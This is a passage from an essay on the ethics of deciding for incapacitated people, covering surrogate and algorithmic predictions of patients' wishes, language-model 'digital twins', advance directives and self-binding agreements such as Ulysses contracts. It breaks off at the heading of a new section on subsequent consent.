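An unconscious patient can't confirm whether a relative has predicted his wishes correctly, so researchers test people who can still decide. They describe an imaginary illness, ask the person which treatments he would want, and separately ask his surrogate (the relative or friend who would decide for him) to predict his answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left him in a coma on a breathing machine and he is unlikely to wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops.

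Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of this kind, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make surrogates more accurate.

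More recent work gives a similar average but is less clear about whether discussing preferences improves accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) lists studies in which surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate. In another, surrogates were more accurate if they had heard the patient discuss her values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites evidence that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. If so, families who have had these discussions may be more confident but no more accurate.

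People probably mispredict others' decisions partly because they use themselves as a guide. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make imaginary end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants tended to predict that their partner would decide much as they would.

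Surrogates can be less accurate than a stranger who knows nothing about the patient and gives the most common answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and their surrogates predicted the choice correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means tossing a coin, which would be right about half the time.

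Statisticians correct for chance agreement with a measure called kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than you would expect from how often each says yes, and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was only 0.18 here and slightly below zero in another scenario.

Substituted judgment is most needed for people like the five refusers. If nearly everyone wants a treatment, a doctor who gives it to an unconscious patient will usually be doing what she would want, even if the doctor knows nothing about her. Enoch's Christian Scientist is a problem because her answer is unusual, and a method of prediction can be very accurate overall while getting every patient like her wrong.

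### Predictions from similar people

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler proposed predicting patients' wishes with a rule based on opinion surveys. Their crude version predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise she doesn't. On scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.) The rule used no information about any individual patient, whereas many of the surrogates had presumably known theirs for decades.

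Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the patient preference predictor. They proposed a large survey asking people what treatment they would want in various situations. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) lists characteristics that the predictor could use, including age, religion and education. A computer would find how these correlate with treatment choices, then estimate how likely a particular incapacitated patient would be to want a particular treatment.

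Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working patient preference predictor using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information typically found in medical records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, but even the best, at 70.6% accuracy, was wrong for about three people in ten.

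Critics of the predictor object mainly to the kind of evidence it uses, rather than its errors. It might predict that the 26-year-old would refuse the feeding tube, based on the fact that most young women of her background would. But being a young woman of that background wouldn't be her reason for refusing. According to the strongest version of this objection, which Earp and colleagues attribute to Stephen John, a decision made for her should rest only on reasons and evidence that she would have taken into account herself.

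Earp and colleagues reply that we don't hold relatives to this standard. If a husband correctly reports what his wife told him last month, nobody minds that he can't explain why she wanted it. This seems right, and it fits Enoch's point that a valid consent form works whatever the patient's reason for signing it. But the husband's evidence came from his wife, so he would probably have noticed if she had said something unusual, while the predictor's evidence comes from other people.

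### A model of one patient

Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised predictor. They would fine-tune a language model (train it further) on text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. The model would estimate which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to make the decision. The supposed advantage is that its predictions can be right even if she differs from other people of her background. In a later reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) write that they are still working on a prototype.

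Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that such a model could not understand the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences, because that requires a shared history with her. Earp and colleagues answer that whether a model could understand this reasoning depends on what "understand" means, and that some preferences don't come from reasoning. Starke and Jox both later worked on the Swiss predictor.

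Marchegiani (2026) raises a more practical objection in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, where "P4" means the personalised predictor. If the 26-year-old once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family should read the message itself, because they can see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. Fine-tuning discards most of this context. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer, probably in something like her own voice, but the answer will be based on patterns from the general population. One such pattern might be that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Her family couldn't easily tell that the answer came from such a pattern. Marchegiani would prefer software that searches the patient's writings and shows the family the relevant passages word for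 word.

The dilemma leaves out patients whose values show in many small choices, none of which settles the question. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) suggests that such cases exist. Researchers asked people to decide who should receive a donated kidney, then tried to predict each person's further decisions from 20 examples. A small neural network fitted separately to each person reached 82% accuracy in one version of the test, so the examples contained useful information about the individual even though none of them gave the answer directly. Yet the language models in the study hardly improved when they received the same examples. A personalised predictor may therefore be possible in principle, but a language model may not be the best way to build one.

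### How much comes from the individual

Most tests of language models as stand-ins for particular people come from survey research, where the models are called "digital twins". *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest. Each twin was a model given one person's answers to over 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic choices and other matters. The paper compares the twins' answers with the people's own on 164 outcomes across 19 new studies. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error, measured as a fraction of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

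| Information the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question, but nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy was 0.748, but a model with no information about the person achieved almost nine-tenths of their gain over random answers. The twins' answers were also closer to that generic model's answers than to those of the people they were supposed to represent.

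The personal data improved the correlation, but that may not be enough for predicting consent. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. If their twins answer 3 and 5 instead of 3 and 3, the answers are now in the right order, but each is still off by one point. The right order may be all a market researcher needs to tell who is keener on a product, but a doctor needs to know whether a particular patient would say yes.

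Other tests are more encouraging. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and put the transcripts into a model's prompt. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that these twins scored 0.83 on a standard social survey, against 0.74 with demographic facts alone. A score of 1 would mean that the twins matched people's answers as closely as people matched their own answers two weeks apart. Kinzinger and Hartmann also built twins of 500 members of a German household panel and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. Their best accuracy was 78.8%, not far above Peng and colleagues' result, but their best correlation was 0.59, about three times as high.

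The difference may be partly due to the questions. The held-back questions came from the same panel survey as the answers the twins received, whereas Peng and colleagues wrote new studies on new subjects. They also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without doing better overall. Models have advanced a good deal since, so current ones could score higher on any of these tests. But a twin seems to capture much more of the individual when it has her answers to similar questions. Similarly, in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), twins given a person's past ratings of messages predicted further ratings better than other methods did.

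Studies of medical choices have also relied on closely related past choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-4, an early model by today's standards, choose between pairs of cancer treatments on behalf of 50 synthetic patients. It was right about 70% of the time when given 28 of a patient's earlier choices, but only 53% when given five. In a later test on kidney transplants with 605 synthetic patients, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same model was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80% after five. One choice reveals little about anybody, so much of that accuracy probably came from preferences that most patients share. The researchers generated the synthetic patients in both studies from real patients' responses. In the transplant study, the synthetic patients' choices followed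 a statistical formula, and real people's choices may be less regular.

An unconscious patient has rarely made 28 earlier choices about comas. Ordinary writing is more often available, but it seems to be a poor basis for prediction. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four older models could use people's Facebook posts to answer a personality questionnaire as those people would. The posts did not consistently improve the answers, and neither did adding more of them. The models did best with people who scored near the middle of each trait and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes. GPT-4's answers matched people's personality scores much more closely when it was given those scores directly, so its main difficulty was probably inferring personality from the posts. A personalised predictor that learned from social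 media could have the same difficulty, and would then be least reliable for the unusual patients it is meant to serve.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

All these tests compare a prediction with what a person says, usually about an imaginary situation. People may choose differently when the situation is real, and some give the answer they think they ought to give. Asking a patient after she recovers can't settle whether the prediction was right either. Earp and colleagues point out that her illness or treatment may have changed her, so that she now gives a different answer from the one she would have given before.

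What a person would say may be the wrong thing to predict, even if we could predict it perfectly. Vallentyne's patient, who didn't know that hospitals test blood, would have ticked "no" on a questionnaire, and a perfectly accurate predictor would reproduce his mistake. It would also predict "no" for both the man who fears needles and the Christian Scientist, though Enoch thinks that only her refusal expresses a deep commitment. A model could instead predict what the person would say if he were better informed or free of his phobia, but we would have no answer of his to compare with that prediction, so we couldn't measure its accuracy to decide whether to trust it.

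A language model used for this kind of idealisation may replace the person's views with its own. Peng and colleagues found that language-model twins knew more than their human counterparts and reasoned more like textbooks, but were also more trusting of other people and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. A twin that differs from the person in these ways has moved towards the model's usual opinions, and there is no reason to think that she would reach those opinions by reflecting on her own. A helper who took the twin's answers for those of her ideal self would be using an external standard without noticing.

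Even an accurate prediction of what someone would choose doesn't replace their own decision. If Enoch's daughter could predict perfectly when he wants salt, he would still be entitled to the final say. This matters less when the patient is unconscious, but much more when people use a convenient prediction as a reason not to ask someone who could answer.

Patients may also care about who decides for them and how. The philosopher Jakob Mainz objects that someone might not want others to infer her wishes from demographic data, much as the colleague in Pallikkathayil's example would lend her book but wants people to ask. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Patients may disagree,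 as Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.8% still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what the patient wants.

Earp and colleagues would let people decide in advance whether to allow a predictor and which data it may use. They also welcome a suggestion by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style that a model could draft a person's instructions for future treatment while she is still well. She could then correct any mistakes, and the instructions she approved would be her own.

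## Prior consent: holding a person to an earlier agreement

When a person writes or approves instructions in advance, others don't have to guess what she would agree to, because she has already agreed. But she may say the opposite when the time comes. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to keep him there even if he begs to be let go. He does beg, and they tie him tighter. Most readers think the crew treat him well. But a surgeon may not hold down a patient who signed a consent form and then changed his mind.

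### When a refusal doesn't count

Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, asks why a present "no" normally overrides an earlier "yes". In one example, Alfred has long wanted an earring and has arranged for a friend to pierce his ear today, but this morning he lost his nerve and called it off. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve at the crucial moment, and that he will later say the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to pierce his ear. Dougherty proposes that, outside binding contracts, we must respect a person's "well-formed" present dissent even if she gave well-formed consent earlier. Other considerations, such as a danger to somebody's life, can outweigh her dissent, but her earlier consent can't.

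Dougherty looks for the reason people can withdraw consent in how this rule benefits us, rather than in Alfred's autonomy. Alfred made the earlier decision himself too, and nobody thinks a man loses his autonomy by acting on an old decision or by keeping a promise, which he can't take back at will. If consent bound people as promises do, Alfred would get his earring, but careless people would get into serious trouble. A man deeply in love might tell his boyfriend that he can enter his home whenever he likes, and still be bound by this after the two have become enemies. With revocable consent, people can still bind themselves to some extent, for example by promising to mow an enemy's lawn for a year if they back out.

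The rule also makes mistakes less likely. Someone about to touch another person can usually ask whether she agrees, but he has to rely on memory to know what she agreed to last week. In one of Dougherty's examples, Maria invites Daniel home for sex after several drinks, and changes her mind by the time they arrive. If her first "yes" were binding, whether Daniel still had her permission would depend on whether she had meant it unconditionally, and on what each of them remembered of a conversation in a bar. A man who deliberately ignored a refusal would also find it easier to defend himself in court.

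So the principle rests on practical advantages, and Dougherty admits that these explain the principle only if a rule's usefulness is a reason to follow it. How the principle applies also depends on what "well-formed" means. If the song has driven Odysseus insane, his refusal is ill-formed, and the crew may ignore it. Dougherty thinks the same is plausibly true of a patient who agrees to surgery without anaesthetic, can't bear the pain and fear once it has started, and asks the surgeon to stop.

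The philosopher Andy Egan devised a harder case for this view. The song of his "Subtle Sirens" changes what listeners want without driving them mad. Odysseus gives up on getting home to his wife and son and calmly, rationally prefers to spend his life listening. Dougherty thinks that the crew must now untie him, and that they are effectively kidnapping him if they don't. Most people seem to disagree. When the audience at a philosophy conference voted by show of hands, 27 thought the crew could keep him tied and 10 thought they couldn't. Dougherty therefore leaves open what makes dissent well-formed. This is unfortunate, because people mostly bind themselves in advance when they expect to refuse later in a way whose validity is disputed. The majority may have been reacting to how the song works on Odysseus rather than to the change in his values. Presumably fewer people would want the crew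 to drag him away if he had come to love the music over five years of living on the island.

### Taking back consent over one's body

Sun argues that people must always be able to revoke consent over their own bodies, even when they are overcome with fear. The main example is a real video that went viral in 2013. A woman called Jessica stands on the edge of a canyon, attached to a rope swing, with a hundred-metre fall in front of her. Her boyfriend Clayton repeatedly counts down from five. She says she no longer wants to jump and doesn't want him to push her, and he assures her he won't. Then he pushes her and laughs. Viewers called him a monster. But in a later interview, Jessica said she had told him earlier that day, "If I can't jump, you need to push me." She was also glad he had done it.

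Sun thinks Clayton still seriously wronged her, and that the surgeon in Dougherty's example wrongs the patient. Pain and fear are legitimate reasons to withdraw consent, and people tend to underestimate them when calm. Suppose a woman agrees to sex knowing she will be afraid, then becomes too frightened and says no. If her partner continues, that is rape, and it seems worse the more frightened she is.

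This is a strong counterexample to the idea that fear makes a refusal ill-formed, but it may have little bearing on the surgeon's case. Having the last say matters especially in sex, as Enoch argues, and the woman comes to no harm if her partner stops, whereas a patient could die if a surgeon stops halfway. Sun also misreads Dougherty as discounting the patient's fear because it has an "alien cause". Dougherty uses that phrase about the Subtle Sirens, whose listener the crew are supposed to release.

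Sun argues that, in general, the standards for giving consent should be high and the standards for revoking it low. A very drunk person can't validly agree to an operation, but we would hesitate to operate on him while he was shouting at us to stop. The reason is moral risk, since acting on a person's body without valid consent seriously wrongs her, whereas holding back despite having her consent usually doesn't. This argument is convincing for Jessica, who would only have missed a swing, but much less so when holding back is also dangerous, as it is for Odysseus.

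Another argument is that a person needs to know more to give consent she can't revoke, just as a shopper checks a sweater more carefully if the shop won't take it back. Sun imagines a designer offering you a dress for a gala a year away. Even if you know everything about the dress, you don't know enough to agree to wear it unaltered whatever happens, because by then you might be pregnant or hate the style. Jessica could likewise have watched dozens of videos of canyon swings without learning how she would feel on the edge. Sun concludes that Jessica's consent was valid only until she took it back.

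That works well for people doing something for the first time. But a woman who has done ten such jumps, and panicked and tried to back out every time, knows quite well how she will feel on the eleventh. Some people with a recurring illness know just as much about their next episode. If these people can't bind themselves, the reason must be something other than ignorance.

Sun's other reason is bodily integrity, which Jonathan Herring and Jesse Wall describe as protecting the point where a person's subjective experience meets the rest of the world. Autonomy gives priority to what a person endorses when she is calm, even if she feels differently now, whereas bodily integrity concerns how she experiences her body at this moment. A terrified person can experience an assault on her bodily integrity whether or not she is reasoning well. This is also why small children should have some control over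 who touches them, although they can't make autonomous choices. Sun concludes that a person has no authority to deprive her future self of the power to protect her body by saying no.

In the most revealing example, a woman tells her family to get her into hospital, even against her will, if she is ever on the brink of suicide. She later has a breakdown, and they do as she asked, though she begs them not to. She becomes so desperate that the doctors lock her in a room by herself. Sun accepts that the family do the right thing overall. But they feel awful afterwards, and Sun thinks this feeling is guilt, which is apt because they have infringed her bodily integrity without her consent. When we rightly break one obligation to meet another, the broken one may still call for regret or an apology. Bernard Williams called what is left over in such cases a moral "remainder".

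This brings Sun much closer to Dougherty in practice. Both could let the crew keep Odysseus tied to the mast. Dougherty would say his refusal doesn't count, and Sun could say it counts but his life matters more. Their views differ in practice when less is at stake. If Jessica's refusal counts, a fun afternoon isn't enough to outweigh it. That seems right, but the example would be clearer without Clayton's promise, just beforehand, not to push her, since some of the viewers' anger may be about that.

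A request that someone has withdrawn may no longer give permission, but it is still good evidence of what she values, and it seems to make overriding her less wrong. It would surely be more serious to commit a woman who had always told her family never to do so than to commit a woman in the same state who had asked for it. Sun notes that people feel less angry with Clayton when they learn what Jessica had told him.

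Sun accepts that, on this view, we can't get permission to give people one kind of help they often want, a push to do what they can't make themselves do. Sun replies, in part, that what Jessica really wanted was to jump, and Clayton couldn't give her that by pushing her.

### When someone's values change

Jessica expected to lose her nerve, but other people try to bind themselves because they expect to want something different. *Parfit and the Russians* quotes an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in which a young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He says that if he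 loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as only "his corrupted later self".

In middle age he does ask. Sun explains that Parfit thinks the man's wife may reasonably feel she has commitments to two different people. The person who receives a promise can normally release the one who made it, but she may feel that the young man who could release her is no longer there. Sun argues that the later request plainly matters to her, which it would not if the young man had had full authority to bind his later self.

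The example concerns land, however, and Sun allows that people can give up property irrevocably, as when they give a present. It is much less clear that someone can bind his later self to a way of life. Suppose the young man had asked his friends to lock him up on a commune if he ever became a conservative. They would not be entitled to do it. He thinks his later self corrupt, the later man will think him naive, and both are sane. Dougherty adds that people's values tend to improve with experience, though not always, so a rule that let the young bind the old would often protect the worse judgment.

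Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, gives a reason for going by a person's present values even when they aren't better than her old ones. Her values are her own judgments about what is worthwhile in her life, and she revises them as she revises other judgments. Someone who weighs her old values against her new ones fails to notice that she has made up her mind. But this applies only if she is *answerable* for the change, meaning that it makes sense to ask her why she now thinks differently. She needn't have changed her mind deliberately, but she must be able to understand what she used to value and why.

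The nobleman can presumably still tell his wife why socialism once appealed to him, whereas a person with dementia may lose a value and be unable to explain why it once appealed to them.

### The contented patient

*Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) retells the best-known case, which Ronald Dworkin introduced in 1993. Margo has advanced dementia and is by all accounts happy. She eats heartily, enjoys the people around her, and spends hours gazing at the same magazines. Years ago, she made clear that she did not want anyone to extend her life if she developed advanced dementia. (Margo was a real patient, but Dworkin imagined her earlier wishes.) If she now catches pneumonia, should her doctors withhold the antibiotics that would easily cure it? Her earlier decision was a refusal rather than a consent, but the question is again whether it binds other people now.

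Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, had already argued that respect for autonomy requires following such a decision. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets each of us shape a life around our own character and convictions. He rejects the idea that we respect people's choices because they know best what is good for them, since we let people smoke even when they agree that they shouldn't. A person with serious dementia has lost the general capacity to shape her life in this way, but her earlier self used that capacity to decide what kind of life she wanted to have led. Dworkin calls her right to have others follow that decision "precedent autonomy".

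Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who wants to be "tied to the mast of his faith", and who signs a document refusing blood even if he later asks for it. When an accident leaves him dying, he pleads for a transfusion because he finds he wants to live. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are certain he will be appalled tomorrow. But suppose the accident has also deranged him, and he demands blood while deranged. Dworkin thinks giving it would then violate the man's autonomy, because he is no longer in charge of his life and so can't revoke the decision he made when he was.

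By this standard, Jessica is like the believer who weakens. She is frightened, but she still has the general capacity to run her life. So Dworkin would probably agree with Sun that Clayton should have listened to her, although their views on dementia differ greatly.

Dworkin calls the consequences of his argument "austere". If a patient with dementia clearly asked in advance not to be treated, her autonomy requires her doctors to withhold treatment, even if she now pleads for her life. He adds that they may be unable to bring themselves to do this, or may have other good reasons to treat her, but treating her would still violate her autonomy. He does not apply this to patients who never made such a decision. For them, it isn't enough that refusing treatment would fit the way they used to live, because autonomy allows only the patient herself to construct her life. What she would have chosen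 is at most evidence of what is good for her. This is consistent with his reply to Rawls about hypothetical agreements.

Sun disagrees about the patient who wants to live, and thinks it wrong to let her die. The argument from bodily integrity seems to apply better to someone who asked in advance for euthanasia and now wants to go on living, because the doctor would have to do something to her body while she objected. A doctor who withholds antibiotics doesn't touch the patient, so if that is also wrong, it is probably because of what she stands to lose.

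The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser focuses on what Margo stands to lose. Franklin-Hall quotes a passage in which Dresser argues that the interests of incompetent patients depend on their present capacities, and that it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many severely impaired people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* summarises Dresser's related argument that whoever decides for Margo can affect only Margo's present and future, so there is no point in serving interests that belong to her past.

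According to the encyclopedia entry, Ronald Dworkin answers this by distinguishing experiential interests, such as enjoying a magazine, from critical interests in having what one values come about. A sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense for others to preserve it for his sake after he has died. Likewise, someone could spare Margo an old age that she would have found degrading, even though she no longer finds it so. But Margo would lose her life, whereas the sailor loses nothing when a friend preserves his boat. Vogelstein notes in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* that Dworkin's answer justifies withholding the antibiotics only if critical interests exist and outweigh Margo's interest in continuing to live happily, and that both claims are disputed.

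Dresser's most practical objection, reported from a talk in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Dresser*, is that people who write directives may not envision how they would experience life with dementia. This resembles Sun's point about the dress. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was wrong about the facts, and following her instructions would not serve her real aims. But people can have other reasons. Vogelstein describes a patient, Jane, who was proud of her intellect and independence and did not want others to remember her as someone who "withered away". Telling the earlier Jane that she would be perfectly content wouldn't have reassured her, and might have upset her more. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995) concludes only that doctors should *sometimes* disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy their lives, and the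 reason behind a directive seems a good way to tell when.

Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, takes a position between the two. She thinks Ronald Dworkin conflates the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them in a complicated world. Alzheimer's disease often destroys the ability to act on values before the ability to hold them. A woman who once prized her independence above everything, and refused treatment in advance for that reason, may now care mainly about her family but be too confused to act on this herself. Dworkin would follow her old values, while Jaworska would follow her present ones and have her helpers put them into practice. Jaworska would return to a person's earlier values only when that person can no longer value anything. She later lowered this threshold from valuing to caring.

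Franklin-Hall objects that this gives odd results. Ms. Bell, who has dementia, happily gives away heirlooms that she always wanted to keep in the family. At 85 she still cares about other things, so on Jaworska's later view her old wish has no bearing on her interests. If by 88 she no longer cares about anything, the wish matters again. Franklin-Hall would rather consider each value separately. Ms. Bell can't understand her former wish, so she never really revised it. He quotes Dennis McKerlie's remark that in such cases "the disease changed her mind". Her old wish therefore still carries some weight, as does her pleasure in giving things away.

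This seems the most sensible of these views, though it leaves more to weigh up, and Franklin-Hall warns against drawing conclusions from it too quickly about life and death. When old and new values conflict, he suggests asking what the person would want just before she became ill, if she could see her present self, sympathised with what that self now cares about, and knew she was about to take her place. That is a question about hypothetical consent, so some of the guesswork comes back, but a directive that gives her reasons would make it much easier to answer.

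### Whether we can respect a wish that has gone

John Davis, whose work Vogelstein discusses, thinks we can respect people's autonomy by acting on a preference they no longer have. He admits that this sounds paradoxical, but compares it to celebrating an event long after it happened. An old wish usually seems irrelevant because a new one has replaced it. For example, a man who no longer wants to go to every Red Sox game may now want to spend the time with his family. Jane has no competent wish about treatment, so nothing has replaced her earlier one.

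Davis also thinks that when two of a person's preferences conflict, we should look for a third preference about which of them to satisfy, which he calls a resolution preference. Someone losing competence may have formed one earlier, as Jane did when she wrote her directive. A child gaining competence may form one only later, so the same idea could support acting on what the child will come to approve. The idea helps less with the nobleman, who has one competent view of how to resolve the conflict at 25 and the opposite competent view at 50.

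Vogelstein replies with the example of Jim, who has ordered a blue car because the colour means a great deal to him. The next day, a rare illness permanently erases all his concepts and memories of colour. The dealer rings Jim's wife to confirm the paint. Jim now has no wish about the colour, so nothing has replaced his old wish, yet his wife doesn't seem to violate his autonomy if she picks another colour. Vogelstein asks why Jane's former desire should bind her doctors if Jim's doesn't bind his wife.

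Unlike Jim, Jane left instructions for exactly this situation. Vogelstein considers a version in which Jim had also said he wanted a blue car even if he stopped caring about it. He doubts that this changes much, because he thinks what a former desire was for shouldn't affect whether it counts. He also suspects that we are biased, since we want other people to follow our own directives.

The suspicion is fair, but Jane's directive is more than a desire with unusual content. Unlike Jim, who merely wanted something, she made a decision about a matter that was hers to decide. If autonomy means living by one's deep commitments, Vogelstein seems to be right, because giving Jane antibiotics can't alienate her from a commitment she has lost. If it means having the final decision, Jane made that decision in her directive and hasn't competently revoked it. Dougherty's principle doesn't change this,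 since it protects only well-formed dissent.

Vogelstein has a better reply to Ronald Dworkin's example of the deranged Jehovah's Witness. The man will reject blood again as soon as he recovers, so he has presumably kept his religious conviction, much as people keep their desires while they are asleep. Doctors who withheld blood would then be respecting a present desire, and the case doesn't support following former ones. The same is true of Odysseus, who still wants to go home while he struggles with the ropes. That helps to explain why Odysseus's case seems so much easier than Jane's, and why it is risky to argue from one to the other.

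### The claim that she is now someone else

A more radical objection to Jane's directive is that the patient with dementia is not the person who wrote it. On some theories, a person continues to exist only as long as enough of her psychology does, including her memories and character. If dementia destroys too much of it, the patient is a new individual, and someone else's instructions can hardly bind her. Dworkin thinks that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he accepts that if he is wrong, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions.

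The claim is hard to accept in full. If Jane is a new individual, it is unclear why her predecessor's savings should pay for her care, or why her predecessor's daughter should visit her. Dougherty shows that if we treat even the ordinary stages of a life as separate people whose consent we need, it would be wrong to give a young woman a fashionable tattoo that she will later regret, because her future self hasn't agreed to it. Nor could anyone be bound by an earlier self's promise.

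Even those who accept the claim disagree about what follows from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that if the later individual is no longer a person, the earlier one has something like a property right over her, much as people can decide what happens to their corpses. This is a startling claim, since the later individual can still enjoy things. Jeff McMahan holds the more moderate view that the same individual survives, but the earlier and later selves have less reason to be concerned for each other as the psychological ties between them weaken. He still lets the earlier self's wishes prevail in a case like Jane's, partly because he thinks a severely demented patient has no strong interest in living on. Jaworska, who wrote the entry, thinks instead that survival matters more to the patient than the shape of her life story mattered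 to the person she was. So people who agree about identity still have to compare the interests of the earlier and later selves to decide what to do.

### What an earlier agreement has to specify

If prior consent can ever help justify acting against a present refusal, the instructions have to be specific. Psychiatric patients sometimes write self-binding directives, also called Ulysses contracts, in which they ask for treatment during a later episode even if they then refuse it. Anyone who writes one needs to settle at least five things. Odysseus settled them better than Jessica did.

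| What to specify | Odysseus | Jessica |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Keep him tied to the mast, whatever he says | Push her off the cliff |
| Trigger | The ship comes within hearing of the Sirens | She "can't jump" |
| Duration | Until the ship has passed them | Unstated |
| Who judges the trigger | The crew | Clayton |
| Way out | None, but the danger soon ends | None |

The earlier agreement should specify the act and the circumstances in which others may carry it out. Dworkin requires a past decision that contemplated the patient's present situation, and many directives fail this test because they are brief and general. A doctor can't tell whether "no life-saving treatment" rules out a week of antibiotics, so it matters that Jane mentioned them. The person must also say that she wants others to go ahead *even if she objects*, because most consent, like Maria's, is implicitly conditional on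 the person not changing her mind. She should also give her reasons, so that others can tell whether a contented old age is what she feared or something she failed to imagine. Bae argues in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* that recording and interpreting directives better would answer many of Dresser's objections.

The trigger should be something others can observe without relying on the refusal itself. The nobleman's trigger fails this test because he tells his wife to treat a request to revoke the document as proof of his corruption, so nothing he said later could count as a change of mind. Jessica's trigger is ambiguous, because "can't jump" might mean she is frozen with fear but still wants to go, or that she has decided against it. The man who asked his brother to keep him off the bridge could be more exact, for example by naming the signs that usually come before a bad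 spell.

Duration matters because people change, as the example of the dress shows. Giving an instruction for the next hour takes much less foresight than giving one for the next 20 years. Dougherty observes that we tolerate binding agreements mainly when the terms are clear, the other party relies on them, and the person bound has little to lose by keeping to them, as with a landlord who can't evict a tenant at will. A person can have a lot to lose by keeping to a directive about her own body, so the directive should probably lapse after a fixed time unless she renews it.

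The person who wants to act shouldn't be the only one who decides whether the trigger has occurred. Clayton both made that decision and did the pushing, and he was enjoying himself. Daniel would have had an even stronger motive to remember Maria's words in his own favour. A written document leaves less room for self-serving memory, and a second judge who has nothing to gain reduces it further.

Finally, she needs a way out of the arrangement. While she is well, she should be able to cancel it by saying so. Once the trigger has occurred, a bare "no" can't be enough, or the document would be useless, but she could still have the right to a fresh opinion on whether she is in the state she described. That won't help someone with advanced dementia, who will never again be able to reconsider. She would have to write the exception beforehand, perhaps by telling her doctors to ignore the directive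 if she seems happy. Jane would not want this exception, but Franklin-Hall notes that some people would, and would say, "Just let me be who I am at that time".

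## Subsequent consent: approval given after the fact

A four-year-old has never been competent to leave instructions for his parents to follow. If they stop him from living on ice cream, they can only hope that he will agree with them when he is older. In an early essay on paternalism, Gerald Dworkin argued that parents may restrict small children, and sometimes must, because small children find it hard to wait for things and often don't understand their own interests. But he saw an important moral limit on this power in the idea that the child will eventually recognise that his parents were right. He called this "future-oriented consent", because it depends on what the child will come to welcome rather than on what he welcomes now.

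In this passage, the parents' power comes from the child's immaturity, and his expected approval only restricts how they use it. Later writers treated approval as what makes interference permissible in the first place, including interference with adults.

### Carter's condition

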